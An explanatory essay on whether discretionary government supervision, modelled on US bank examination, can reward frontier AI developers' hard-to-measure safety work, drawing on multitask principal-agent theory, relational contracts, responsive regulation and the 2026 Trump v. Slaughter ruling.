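# Discretionary supervisory judgment as a remedy for AI safety effort that cannot be measured

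## What problem is supervisory judgment meant to solve?

Supervision is government oversight in which officials can demand non-public information from a firm and use their own judgment about how to respond. It developed in banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that oversees national banks, has more than 160 years of experience with it, as its then acting head noted in *Evolving Bank Supervision* (Hsu, 2024). Nuclear regulators post inspectors at power plants on a similar principle. Some writers on AI policy would now extend supervision to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

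Some of the work that makes an AI system safe cannot be measured. A rule can require a developer to run a test, and a reward can depend on the test's score, but it is hard to require or reward careful thought about a strange result in the same way. If regulators reward the work they can measure, developers have a reason to move people onto that work and away from the rest. Supervisory judgment is a proposed solution to this incentive problem, in which a well-informed official assesses the unmeasured work and attaches consequences to that assessment.

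### Supervision and rule enforcement

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills adopts a definition of supervision from banking that combines access to information with discretionary authority. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and request more information, all without opening a formal investigation. They then choose how to respond to what they learn. They can give informal guidance, demand changes, delay a product launch or take formal enforcement action.

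The two elements depend on each other. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* observes that an official who may ask for more than the standard report is already exercising discretion, because somebody has to choose what to ask for. Being able to see everything would also be of little use if the official could not act on it.

Enforcing a rule is a narrower job than supervision, because the rule exists before the firm acts and the enforcer only has to find out whether the firm broke it. Hsu likens regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. A driver can keep to the limit and still follow the car in front too closely, which an observer in the passenger seat would notice. In practice the same officials often do both jobs. In *Bank Supervision*, a review of the economic research, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) describe examiners who check compliance with regulations,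 assess a bank's internal controls and risk management, and order remedies to fit what they find.

Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor, writes that bank supervision has few parallels elsewhere in administrative law, but Wills counts aviation, nuclear power, food and drugs, and environmental protection among the supervised industries. The disagreement is probably one of degree, since many agencies can inspect but fewer have as much discretion as bank supervisors over how to respond to what they find.

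Rule enforcers and supervisors also work with different kinds of information. In *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), New York Fed economists describe rule-making regulators as using "hard" information, such as a bank's capital and its lines of business. Supervisors can add soft information, such as how good the bank's risk managers are and whether their colleagues sideline them in important decisions. Hirtle and Kovner borrow a fuller account from research on lending. Hard information is quantitative, easy to store and independent of whoever collected it. Soft information, such as a loan officer's sense of a local shopkeeper, is difficult to summarize in a score and loses value outside the setting where it was gathered.

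### Measured, observable and verifiable effort

When a developer prepares to release a model, its staff may run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help a user plan a cyberattack. This work is measured effort because it produces figures that a rule or reward can be based on: the number of evaluations run, the number of model versions covered and the scores.

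Suppose that during an evaluation the model abandons a task halfway for no visible reason. The team can rerun the test, find that the problem does not recur, and close the ticket. Or it can spend three weeks finding out what happened, at the risk of learning something that delays the release. A person who knows the field, reads the message thread and asks the engineers what they tried will often form a sound view of how seriously they investigated. That view is harder to prove in court, because the record may look much the same either way, with one anomaly opened and closed, and the developer's lawyers can find an expert to call the short inquiry reasonable.

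Economists call this kind of effort observable but not verifiable. The parties involved can see it but cannot prove it to a court or another outsider, so no enforceable contract or bright-line rule can depend on it. A slide in the New York Fed's *Economics of bank supervision* (2016) pairs hard, verifiable information with regulation and soft, observable information with supervision.

Even a well-informed observer cannot see some kinds of effort. If an engineer worries about how a model was trained, thinks it over for an evening and never writes it down, no official will ever learn whether the engineer was conscientious that evening. In finance, employees may not use personal email or messaging for work, so that supervisors can access what they wrote, yet *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that two people can still have "a quiet word in person". An examiner who asks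 the right question may bring out an unspoken worry, but supervisors cannot reward effort that left no trace anyone could see.

The half-pursued anomaly and the unrecorded worry both count as unmeasured effort, but supervisory judgment can help only with the first. How much that matters depends on how much of safety existing metrics capture. In nuclear power and finance, regulators have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor core. The same essay notes that there is no consensus on how to measure the safety of a frontier AI model, and concludes that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. That seems right, although a supervisor without an agreed measure also has less to judge by.

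### The multitask problem

Rewarding the measurable part of safety work can do harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, using teachers' pay as its opening case. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may drill the basic skills that the tests cover and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking or writing. Critics of such schemes preferred a flat salary, and the paper sets out conditions under which they are right.

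The model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The agent divides effort among several tasks and bears a private cost that depends on all of them together. The principal cannot see effort, only a signal for each task equal to the effort plus random error, and the agent's pay rises in proportion to the signals. The agent then increases effort on each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns. If effort on one task makes additional effort on another more costly, the tasks are substitutes, and a stronger reward for one reduces effort on the other.

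A small example shows the sizes involved. Let a developer choose measured safety effort x and unmeasured safety effort y so as to maximise

(1 + b)x + (1 + d)y − x²/2 − y²/2 − xy/2

Each 1 stands for what the firm gains from that effort on its own account, through fewer embarrassing failures or because its staff care. The reward on the metric is b, and d is the reward that comes from a supervisor's judgment. The squared terms make each kind of effort more costly the more of it there is, and xy/2 is the competition between them for the same people. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal cost gives 1 + b = x + y/2 and 1 + d = y + x/2, and hence

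x = (4/3)(1 + b) − (2/3)(1 + d)

y = (4/3)(1 + d) − (2/3)(1 + b)

So each unit of reward on the metric adds 4/3 to measured effort and subtracts 2/3 from unmeasured effort. To compare policies, suppose the public gains 1 from each unit of either effort, on top of the firm's own gain. The last column of the table shows the combined gain to the firm and the public, minus the cost of the effort. Rewards cancel out of this total because one side pays what the other receives.

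| Reward on metric (b) | Reward from judgment (d) | Measured effort (x) | Unmeasured effort (y) | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Between the first row and the third, the metric triples and total effort rises from 1.33 to 2, but unmeasured effort falls to zero and the joint value returns to its level with no reward. A regulator who watched only the metric would call the policy a success. In the last row, the supervisor's judgment carries the same reward as the metric. Measured effort is lower than in the third row, but the outcome is the best of the four.

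In his Nobel lecture on this work, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) gives the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a probable example of the problem. BP pressed its exploration arm for measurable results. Safety was harder to monitor, and each slightly late repair to a backup system could look like a small risk. Holmström treats the Wells Fargo scandal as a related but distinct failure. The bank measured its branch managers' sales performance daily, and some of them opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The problem there was mainly that a worthless activity raised the score, rather than that a valuable task went unrewarded. An AI developer could similarly raise its score by running many easy evaluations.

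The argument depends on the tasks being substitutes, but they may instead be complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks are complements in the agent's cost, the case for rewarding the measurable one gets stronger. If the sign of the last term in the example is reversed, to + xy/2, then raising b from 0 to 1 with d at zero increases unmeasured effort from 2 to 2.67. Safety work plausibly involves both relationships. Teams come across anomalies by running evaluations, and a good test harness makes the follow-up easier. In the weeks before a release, though, the same few specialists must either produce the required results or investigate the strange one, so the tasks seem more like substitutes. Theory alone can't establish which effect is larger in a given company.

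### Why a noisy judgment deserves less weight

In the last row of the table the supervisor reads unmeasured effort perfectly. No real one does. The model has a formula for how much a reward should lean on an imperfect signal. When the tasks do not interact and the errors are independent, the best weight on task i is

αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r Cᵢᵢ σᵢ²)

Here Bᵢ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the task, r is the agent's aversion to risk, Cᵢᵢ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises, and σᵢ² is the variance of the error in the signal. More noise increases the denominator and so reduces the weight, because a reward tied to a noisy signal pays partly for luck. The agent dislikes this risk and needs compensation for it. That compensation grows with the square of the weight, while each further increase in the weight yields less useful effort, so the best weight is lower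 when the signal is noisier.

For tasks that do interact, the weights have to be set together:

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′

In this version α is the list of weights, B′ the list of marginal values, [Cᵢⱼ] the table of cost interactions, Σ the table of error variances and covariances, and I the identity matrix. In the example, where the metric is exact and the supervisor is noisy, the formula implies that a regulator should put less weight on the metric as the supervisor's judgment becomes less accurate, even though the metric is as accurate as before. Let v be risk aversion times the variance of the supervisor's error. At v = 0 both weights should be 1. At v = 1 the weight on the judgment should fall to 0.5 and the weight on the metric to 0.75. At v = 4 they should be 0.2 and 0.6. Measured effort stays at 1.33 throughout, while unmeasured effort falls from 1.33 to 0.83 to 0.53.

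A large company may not be risk-averse in the way an employee is, but Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a similar cost can arise with a risk-neutral agent, for instance one who can waste resources on manipulating the measure. A more serious limit is that σ² describes errors that average out, so the formula does not cover a supervisor who consistently favours the firm.

*Regulation, Supervision, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Repullo, 2025) models a supervisor who receives a private, imperfect signal of a bank's future solvency and may close the bank early because of it. No court could verify the signal. In the model, supervision reduces the bank's risk-taking whatever the quality of the signal. When the signal is already fairly good, adding noise reduces risk-taking further, because a mistaken signal can close a sound bank and managers take less risk in anticipation, but it also lowers welfare. Caution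 among supervised firms is therefore weak evidence that their supervisor judges well.

### Weakening the metric instead

In the multitask model, the first remedy for hard-to-measure work is to change rewards rather than add supervision. Holmström's lecture gives two ways to do this. The principal can reward the work directly, however bad the measure. Or, without needing anyone to judge the work, the principal can cut the reward for the competing task, which makes time spent on the hard-to-measure work less of a sacrifice.

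In the example, a regulator without a supervisor does best by setting b at 0.5, half of what measured effort is worth to the public (second row of the table). Unmeasured effort is then 0.33, compared with zero under a full reward and about four times as much under an accurate supervisor. Measured effort is 1.33, compared with 2 under a full reward, so some useful work is lost. The joint value is 2.17, compared with 2.67 under an accurate supervisor.

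Sometimes it is best not to reward measured performance at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-remodelling contractor who divides a fixed amount of attention between finishing on time, which can be measured, and courtesy and care, which cannot. If the job is worthless without care, any bonus for punctuality reduces care to nothing, and a flat fee is best even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without any incentive and will divide it between tasks however the client prefers. That may be reasonable for a school that hires dedicated teachers, but for an AI developer it means trusting the company's own interest in safety, which a regulator presumably doubts.

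A regulator also faces a difficulty that an employer does not, because an employer sets most of the rewards an employee responds to, while a regulator controls only a few of a developer's. If customers and investors already reward good published evaluation scores, say by another 0.5 on x, then setting b at zero produces the outcome in the second row of the table, not the first. To reach the first row, the regulator would have to penalize measured safety work. The mathematics allows negative weights, but a legislature seems very unlikely to vote for one.

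When rewards work badly, principals can instead restrict the agent's other activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. But restrictions can rule out valuable work. In their illustration, the principal forbids the more valuable of two side activities because the agent would spend too long on it. Principals can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on flat pay. A developer could do something similar with a separate investigations team. But they warn that some tasks cannot be separated, such as speed and attention to detail on a production line, and noticing an anomaly may well be inseparable from running the test.

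### What a supervisor would have to get right

These drawbacks are a reason to consider supervision, but not to make it the default. Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would limit it to cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal and where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. A supervisor must supply a real d to do better than a weakened metric, and that requires more than a statute granting the power to supervise.

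Supervisors must first be able to see a firm's safety effort. Legal access helps, but firms produce far more material than any team of officials can read, and *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that supervisors depend on the firm to select and summarise it. The firm's summary may leave out the discussion in which somebody decided to stop looking for problems.

The supervisor must then judge the effort fairly, giving similar effort similar credit. The New York Fed economists include both kinds of mistake in their model, a good signal from a bank in trouble and a bad signal from a sound one. Such mistakes are slow to correct because, they argue, it is nearly impossible to tell from a single failure whether the bank took too much risk, was unlucky, or was misread by its supervisors. Hsu, who supervised investment banks at the Securities and Exchange Commission before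 the 2008 crisis, also describes how supervisors who fear public criticism retreat to preapproved checklists and stop exercising judgment. In the example, a checklist is another metric, so a supervisor who scores developers on one adds to b while appearing to supply d.

Finally, the developer must believe that the judgment will have consequences. It chooses its effort before the verdict, so d affects that choice only through what the developer expects. Because no court can verify the effort, none can hold the official to a promise about it. The promise has to rest on something else, such as the value both sides place on their future dealings, an arrangement economists call a relational contract. The official will also be tempted to relent. In the New York Fed model, supervisors would get better behaviour from banks if they could commit in advance to a harsher response than they will later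 find worthwhile. If a developer expects the official to relent, it will plan as though d were zero. With a full reward on the metric, it will then choose 2 units of measured effort and no unmeasured effort, even if the official can observe the unmeasured kind clearly.

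## When is a supervisor's promise to reward unmeasured effort believable?

Suppose a supervisor tells developers that those who investigate strange test results properly will earn relief, meaning fewer requests for information and faster decisions on new products. A developer has to pay for the investigation first, so the supervisor already has the benefit of it by the time the relief is due. Granting the relief takes staff time and exposes the supervisor to blame if the developer later causes harm. If the supervisor withholds it, the developer can't sue, because a court can't verify the developer's effort.

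Employers face the same temptation when they promise discretionary bonuses, and economists' theory of relational contracts explains when workers can believe those promises. The theory partly applies to regulators, though they lack some of the tools that make such promises work between firms and workers.

### Promises without a court

If the parties will deal with each other only once, the promise is worthless. The employer would keep the bonus, and the worker, expecting this, does the minimum. If they deal repeatedly, pay can depend on performance that no court can verify, provided the relationship makes it worth the employer's while to pay. Bull showed this in *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (1987), and MacLeod and Malcomson restate it in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment* (2023), which looks back on their 1989 article of the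 same name.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, a working paper published in final form a year later, give a compact version. The employer offers a salary plus a bonus b for good work, which both sides can recognize but cannot prove to a court. The worker trusts the employer until the employer withholds an earned bonus, and never again after that. Let V be the employer's expected profit per period from an honest relationship, and r the rate at which the employer discounts future profit. A profit of V in every future period is worth V/r today, so the employer pays the bonus if

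V/r ≥ b

In their numerical illustration, an employer with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise the ideal bonus. At 7% the most it can promise is about 0.89 of the ideal, and at 10% it can promise nothing. Their formula implies that the largest credible bonus is about half the ideal at 8.5% and drops to zero just above that rate.

MacLeod and Malcomson's 1989 theorem is more general. A given level of performance is sustainable only if the two parties' combined future losses from ending the relationship, discounted to the present, are at least as large as the cost of that performance. It does not matter which party has more to lose, because payments can shift the gains between them. For instance, an employer with too little at stake can pay a lower salary, which gives it more reason to continue the relationship.

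A developer may have billions at stake, but it cannot lawfully pay an official to keep a promise. The supervisor's promise is therefore believable only if the supervisor's own stake in the relationship outweighs the temptation to break it.

### A worked example

Let granting earned relief cost the supervisor 4 in work and blame. Let continued cooperation be worth 3 a year to the supervisor, after allowing for the cost of later relief and compared with what the supervisor could achieve without it. The discount factor δ is the present value of 1 unit next year. By withholding the relief, the supervisor saves 4 now but loses 3δ next year, 3δ² the year after, and so on. These losses add up to 3δ/(1 − δ), so the promise holds only if

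3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4

which requires δ to be at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

Impatience alone is unlikely to make the supervisor break the promise. If the supervisor values next year's cooperation at 95% of this year's, future cooperation is worth 57, far more than 4. But new leadership may drop the policy, and then the supervisor no longer benefits from a reputation for keeping it. Baker and colleagues note that the discount rate can include the chance that the relationship ends. With a 30% chance each year that new leaders drop the policy, δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. Future cooperation is then worth about 6, and the promise is still believable. With a 50% chance, δ is about 0.48, future cooperation is worth 2.7, and the promise is no longer believable.

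The break-even chance of about 40% a year looks reassuring, but it depends heavily on the assumption that cooperation is worth 3. The table shows how it changes with that value when pure discounting and the cost of relief stay the same.

| Yearly value of cooperation to the supervisor | Lowest δ at which the promise holds | Highest yearly chance of the policy ending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 40% |
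| 2 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 6% |

An official's personal stake may well be nearer the bottom of the table than the top, since most of the benefit of safer AI goes to the public, while the official takes the blame for a mistaken favour. Developers may not know which row applies. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) studies a principal that privately knows how good its alternatives to the relationship are. If the principal sets the terms, it wants to understate those alternatives to make its promises seem more credible, and then to break the promises. A regulator's new leaders could likewise exaggerate how much they need developers' cooperation.

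The supervisor has more to lose from breaking a promise if other developers are watching. Suppose three developers would all stop cooperating if the supervisor cheated one of them. In a year when the supervisor owes relief to only one, it saves 4 by breaking the promise but loses 9 a year, so it would keep the promise even with a 50% chance of the policy ending. If it owes relief to all three at once, the gain from breaking the promise triples too, and the advantage disappears. This works only if developers can see how the supervisor treated the others, which confidential supervision makes difficult.

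Levin (2003) extended the model to cases in which effort affects results only with some probability. According to MacLeod and Malcomson, the best scheme under certain statistical conditions has just two levels of pay, one for results below a threshold and one for results above it. Because the employer can credibly promise only a limited reward, it does best to concentrate that reward on the outcomes that most clearly indicate effort. A supervisor with limited credibility might similarly do better to promise one substantial form of relief for clearly good work than to promise relief on a finely graded scale.

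The threat to stop cooperating after a broken promise may not be credible, because both sides would be better off cooperating again. A supervisor that expects to be forgiven has little reason to keep its word. MacLeod and Malcomson describe a solution in which the parties resume cooperation, but on terms that give all the future gains to the injured side. This solution assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and can transfer value freely. A supervisor and a developer can't easily make such transfers, so the problem partly remains for them.

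### When only the supervisor knows the assessment

The cases so far are ones in which both sides know whether the developer earned its relief, but often they won't. A supervisor may base its view on a comparison with competitors whose files it can't disclose, or on an impression of how engineers answered its questions.

If refusing relief saves the supervisor 4, it can report a bad impression every time, and the developer will never be able to show otherwise. The supervisor has no reason to lie only if it is equally well off whichever report it makes, and the developer has a reason to work only if a bad report leaves it worse off. Both conditions can hold only if the developer's loss goes to an outsider or is wasted, instead of going to the supervisor. *Stochastic contracts and subjective evaluations* (Lang, 2023) traces this result through more than three decades of research on subjective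 evaluation. Economists call such a loss burning money, often as a metaphor for conflict, such as a quarrel that hurts both sides.

Regulators are in some ways better placed than employers to make this promise believable. An employer keeps the money when it refuses a bonus, whereas a fine can go to the Treasury, and the regulator doesn't receive the revenue a developer loses when a launch is delayed. But refusing relief still saves the supervisor work and blame. The law could offset this by requiring a supervisor that refuses relief to, for example, carry out extra inspections and defend its reasons to a senior colleague. If the burden of those duties is also 4, the supervisor gains nothing by misreporting.

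Some of this waste will occur. When both sides can see performance, the threat of conflict is enough, and in the model nobody has to carry it out. MacLeod and Malcomson explain that some conflict must happen if the assessment is private, because a hard-working agent will sometimes make a bad impression and must still bear the penalty. This is a real drawback of supervising unmeasured effort, even when the supervisor is honest.

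*Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, 2003) finds that under the best contract in these conditions, pay varies less than it would if a court could verify performance. This suggests that a supervisor should treat most developers alike and penalize only clearly poor work, which limits how well the supervisor's judgment can separate good effort from excellent effort.

Lang identifies two ways to reduce the waste. First, the principal can explain its objectives, so that the agent is more likely to judge its own work as the principal does. Penalties can then apply only when the two disagree, which in the model need not happen at all. Second, the principal can make pay partly random after a bad report, through stock options or an arbitration process with an uncertain result. Because the agent dislikes the risk more than the principal does, this leaves the agent worse off without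 any money going to a third party. The first idea seems useful for supervisors. The second requires the developer to be more averse to risk than the regulator, which is doubtful for a large company, and a court would probably overturn a decision about a company's product that a regulator had openly made by drawing lots.

### How better metrics affect the promise

Better safety metrics leave less for the supervisor to judge, but they may not always help. Baker and colleagues show that metrics can make a supervisor either more or less likely to keep its promises.

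In this model, the employer can combine the informal bonus with an enforceable payment based on a flawed metric. Extra work sometimes raises both the metric and the worker's real contribution, and sometimes raises only one of them. The more this relationship varies, the more distorted the metric. An employer who breaks the informal promise can still use the metric afterwards. If the metric is good enough for the employer to make a profit without the workers' trust, the employer has less to lose by breaking the promise, and if the metric is sufficiently accurate, no informal bonus is credible. If the metric is too poor to support a profitable contract alone, improving it makes the honest relationship more valuable without giving the employer a better alternative, so the employer has more to lose by breaking the promise and can credibly offer a larger bonus.

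In their illustration with a 9% discount rate, when the metric's distortion falls within a certain range, neither the metric nor the informal bonus is viable alone, but the two work together. So an imperfect metric can sometimes make discretionary judgment possible.

The supervision example shows both effects. Suppose a new set of evaluations improves results by 1.5 a year. If the regulator gets this benefit only while developers cooperate, cooperation becomes worth 4.5 a year, and the promise is just believable even at a 50% chance of the policy ending, where it previously failed. If the regulator gets the benefit only when it relies on metrics alone, the value of keeping developers' trust falls to 1.5 a year, and the promise is no longer believable at a 30% chance. Without an agreed measure of a frontier model's safety, a regulator today would have a poor alternative to cooperation, so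 modest improvements in evaluation probably make supervisory promises more credible. That could reverse if metrics become good enough for officials to think they can manage without judgment.

Baker and colleagues offer case studies as evidence. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid its workers about half their earnings by the piece and half through a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses came to about twice the company's net income, so it had a strong temptation to withhold them. Baker and colleagues argue that piece rates helped to make the workforce so productive that losing its trust would have cost more than withholding the bonuses would have saved. At IBM, by contrast, employees stopped believing in the company's informal promise of lifetime employment after several years of falling profits, even while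 the company tried to appear to honour it. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, since other explanations could account for them.

The same authors examine a mixed design in which a rule fixes part of the reward and the employer adjusts the rest. A larger fixed part leaves less for the employer to withhold, but it also distorts effort towards the metric. In the supervision example, suppose a rule guarantees half the relief to any developer that passes certain evaluations. If the supervisor then gives up 2 rather than 4 by keeping the rest of the promise, δ need only be 0.4, and the promise is believable even with a 50% chance of the policy ending. However, the guarantee brings back some of the multitask problem that supervision was meant to solve.

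### Paying in relief and punishing candour

A regulator cannot give a developer a bonus, so it has to reward effort with lighter scrutiny or faster approval. Under lighter scrutiny, the supervisor visits less often and so learns less about the next year's effort. Faster approval avoids this problem, but it has little value to a developer with no product waiting. Granting relief can also suddenly become riskier for the supervisor. After an accident elsewhere in the industry, an official who relaxes oversight of anyone may face three times the usual blame. In the example, raising the supervisor's loss from granting relief from 4 to 12 would raise the required δ to 0.8. A promise that held in a quiet year would then fail when developers most wanted to know whether they could rely on it.

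Candour can also hurt a developer, because showing its supervisor how thoroughly it can investigate an anomaly reveals what the supervisor could demand every time. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which good performance today leads to a tougher standard tomorrow. Suppose an impressive investigation earns a developer relief worth 2 but leads the supervisor to add permanent requirements costing 0.5 a year, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those requirements cost 4.5 in present value, so the developer does better to hide what it can do. It would gain from showing its ability only if the added requirements cost less than about 0.22 a year.

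Work that MacLeod and Malcomson review suggests that this is a deep problem. In a 2016 article, Malcomson studied suppliers whose costs differ and are unknown to their customers. When the relationship is too weak to support ideal performance, and the parties make the most of whatever they learn, the customer can never learn every supplier's exact cost. Once a supplier reveals that its costs are low, the customer asks for as much as it can get, and the supplier keeps no gain from the relationship. Low-cost suppliers therefore have a reason to imitate high-cost ones. In later numerical examples, suppliers sorted themselves into at most a few broad groups. By analogy, a supervisor should expect to learn only roughly how capable a developer's safety team is.

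A supervisor could promise not to raise its demands in response to good work. Lincoln Electric made a similar promise, saying it would change its piece rates only after important technological innovations. Baker and colleagues point out that this policy was also an informal promise, backed only by the company's reputation. The exception for new technology would also be hard to limit in AI, because each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked, and a supervisor could present almost any new demand as a response to them.

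### Reciprocal enforcement

Writers on regulation reached similar ideas. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), Scholz described the relationship between an inspector and a firm as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. The firm can comply with the purpose of a rule or look for ways around it, and the agency can apply the rule flexibly or enforce it to the letter. A firm does best by evading a flexible agency, and an agency does best by prosecuting every technical breach by a firm that is trying in good faith to comply. But if the firm evades and the agency enforces to the letter, both do worse than if the firm complies in good faith and the agency is flexible. Scholz proposed that agencies play tit for tat, which means starting flexibly, getting tough with firms that evade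 and becoming flexible again when they improve.

Ayres and Braithwaite developed this into a general approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured an agency's powers as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and loss of a licence in layers above it. The regulator begins at the base, moves up if the firm doesn't cooperate, and comes back down when it does. The severe penalties at the top make persuasion more effective, because the firm knows what could follow. Intermediate penalties also make the agency's threats more credible, because firms know that an agency whose only sanction is to close them will rarely use it.

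Responsive regulation suits unmeasured effort in some ways, because a developer can earn a return from tough treatment to persuasion. But tit for tat works only if each side can tell what the other did. If a supervisor mistakes a careful but unsuccessful investigation for neglect, it gets tough, the developer stops volunteering information, and the supervisor takes the silence as confirmation. Between two strict reciprocators, a single misreading can start a long series of retaliations. Supervisors will misread unmeasured work fairly often, so they would need to respond slowly to a single bad impression, which gives a careless developer more room to neglect safety. I think this is the main reason to doubt that reciprocity alone can make a supervisor's promise believable.

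### Changes of leadership and *Trump v. Slaughter*

The worked example spreads the risk of a policy ending evenly over the years, but in practice the risk is concentrated around elections, which makes the promise less believable. Suppose cooperation is worth 1.2 a year to the supervisor and there is an even chance every four years that a new president drops the policy. Spread evenly, that risk is about 16% a year, so future cooperation is worth 4.8 and the promise holds. With all the risk at the election, future cooperation is worth only 3.6 in the last year of a term, so the supervisor would withhold the relief. Developers foresee this and stop cooperating in that year. That reduces the value of keeping the promise in the third year to 2.6, so the promise fails then too, and by the same reasoning it fails in the second and first years.

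The United States used to have a partial remedy. Congress could put a regulator under a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. A new president could choose a new chair at once but might wait years to replace a majority. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's protection against removal was unconstitutional. It also overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to protect multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal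 Protections* (2026).

The Court's reasoning covers officials who carry out the law under the president's general control. It applied to the FTC because the agency makes binding rules, investigates and penalizes companies, and sues them. It would very probably apply to a US AI supervisor with similar powers. The dissenting justices raised the interests of regulated firms that had relied on independent agencies, but the majority gave more weight to the public's interest in knowing whom to hold responsible.

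The ruling gives developers less reason to trust a supervisor's promise, because it increases the chance that a change of president will end the policy. A president can also dismiss an agency head in the middle of a term for keeping an unpopular promise. But the effect is easy to exaggerate, because fixed terms never guaranteed a fixed policy. The majority argued that agencies insulated from the president often become more subservient to Congress. A president who supports the policy can now impose it on reluctant agencies. Agencies can also change policy by rule, as US bank regulators did in 2026.

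The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. In *Trump v. Cook*, a companion case decided the same day, it ruled against the dismissal of a Federal Reserve governor. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow, about the governor's chance to answer the charges. The trade publication HR Dive reports that the Court also drew on a long tradition of independent monetary policy. The governors also oversee bank supervision, so they may keep some protection in that role too, but a new AI agency would have no such tradition to appeal to.

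Career staff could provide some of the continuity that agency heads cannot. An examiner who has dealt with a developer for years may preserve informal understandings when the agency's leadership changes, unless the agency rotates examiners to prevent capture. But career staff may now provide less continuity than they did. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and might extend the president's power to ordinary federal workers, although other precedents still protect them.

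Congress may still be able to protect a body that only investigates and reports. The Supreme Court distinguished the power to seek penalties in court from powers to gather and publish information, which may only assist Congress in its work. An independent board with only these information powers could assess developers' unmeasured effort and keep its standards steady across administrations. It could not grant relief or impose penalties, so a developer's reward would still depend on what a removable official, or the developer's customers and insurers, chose to do with the board's findings.

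## How do bank examiners turn judgment into consequences?

US bank examiners assess a bank's work, including the parts that cannot be measured, and their assessment changes what the bank pays and what it may do. A purely investigative board would have to leave those consequences to another body. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2015) describes how this works at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest US banks. It draws on conversations with the bank's supervisory staff in 2014 and on internal records of hours worked and actions taken. US regulators revised the grades and written findings that examiners give banks in 2026, so some details describe the earlier system.

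### Inside a supervisory team

The New York Fed assigned each of the largest banks its own supervisory team. In 2014 these teams had between 9 and 21 members, plus specialists in risks such as credit and liquidity. Most members had counterparts inside the bank. The team's leader dealt with the chief executive and the board, financial analysts dealt with the chief financial officer, and risk specialists dealt with internal auditors and risk managers.

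Members of the New York Fed's teams had to move on after five years at most, and leaders stayed for only 2.3 years on average. Rotation helps keep examiners independent of the bank, though it cuts short any informal understandings between them. The New York Fed was also moving its teams out of offices inside the banks, partly to protect that independence, and the share of hours they spent on site fell from about 90% to 55%.

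Much of examiners' work is continuous monitoring, in which they regularly meet with managers and read internal reports. They ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" and often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They pay particular attention to reports written for the board, which show what the decision-makers knew. Banks supply so many reports that examiners look mainly for changes.

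If monitoring raises a concern, the team can monitor the bank more closely or open a formal examination. In a target examination, it compares one part of the bank's work with the bank's own policies, regulatory standards or the practice of similar banks. The team requests documents, writes down the questions it wants to answer and may test individual transactions. It then presents its results to managers and sends a formal report. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu writes that an examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks. Teams therefore often prefer closer monitoring, which can involve the same work with less procedure.

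Examiners also carry out horizontal reviews, which cover one issue at several banks. These reviews help them give similar credit for similar effort. According to Hsu, before the 2008 crisis separate teams applied different standards, and many believed their own bank was above average. Supervisors responded with committees and standard procedures, which made judgments more consistent but slower. By 2014, about half of the New York teams' work covered more than one bank.

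### From findings to enforcement orders

When examiners find a weakness, they usually issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written criticism with a deadline for correcting the weakness. A more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention, covers serious risks, significant breaches of law and earlier criticisms that the bank has neglected. The Federal Reserve derives its authority to issue these criticisms from supervisory practice. Banks respond partly because of the consequences they may face if they don't.

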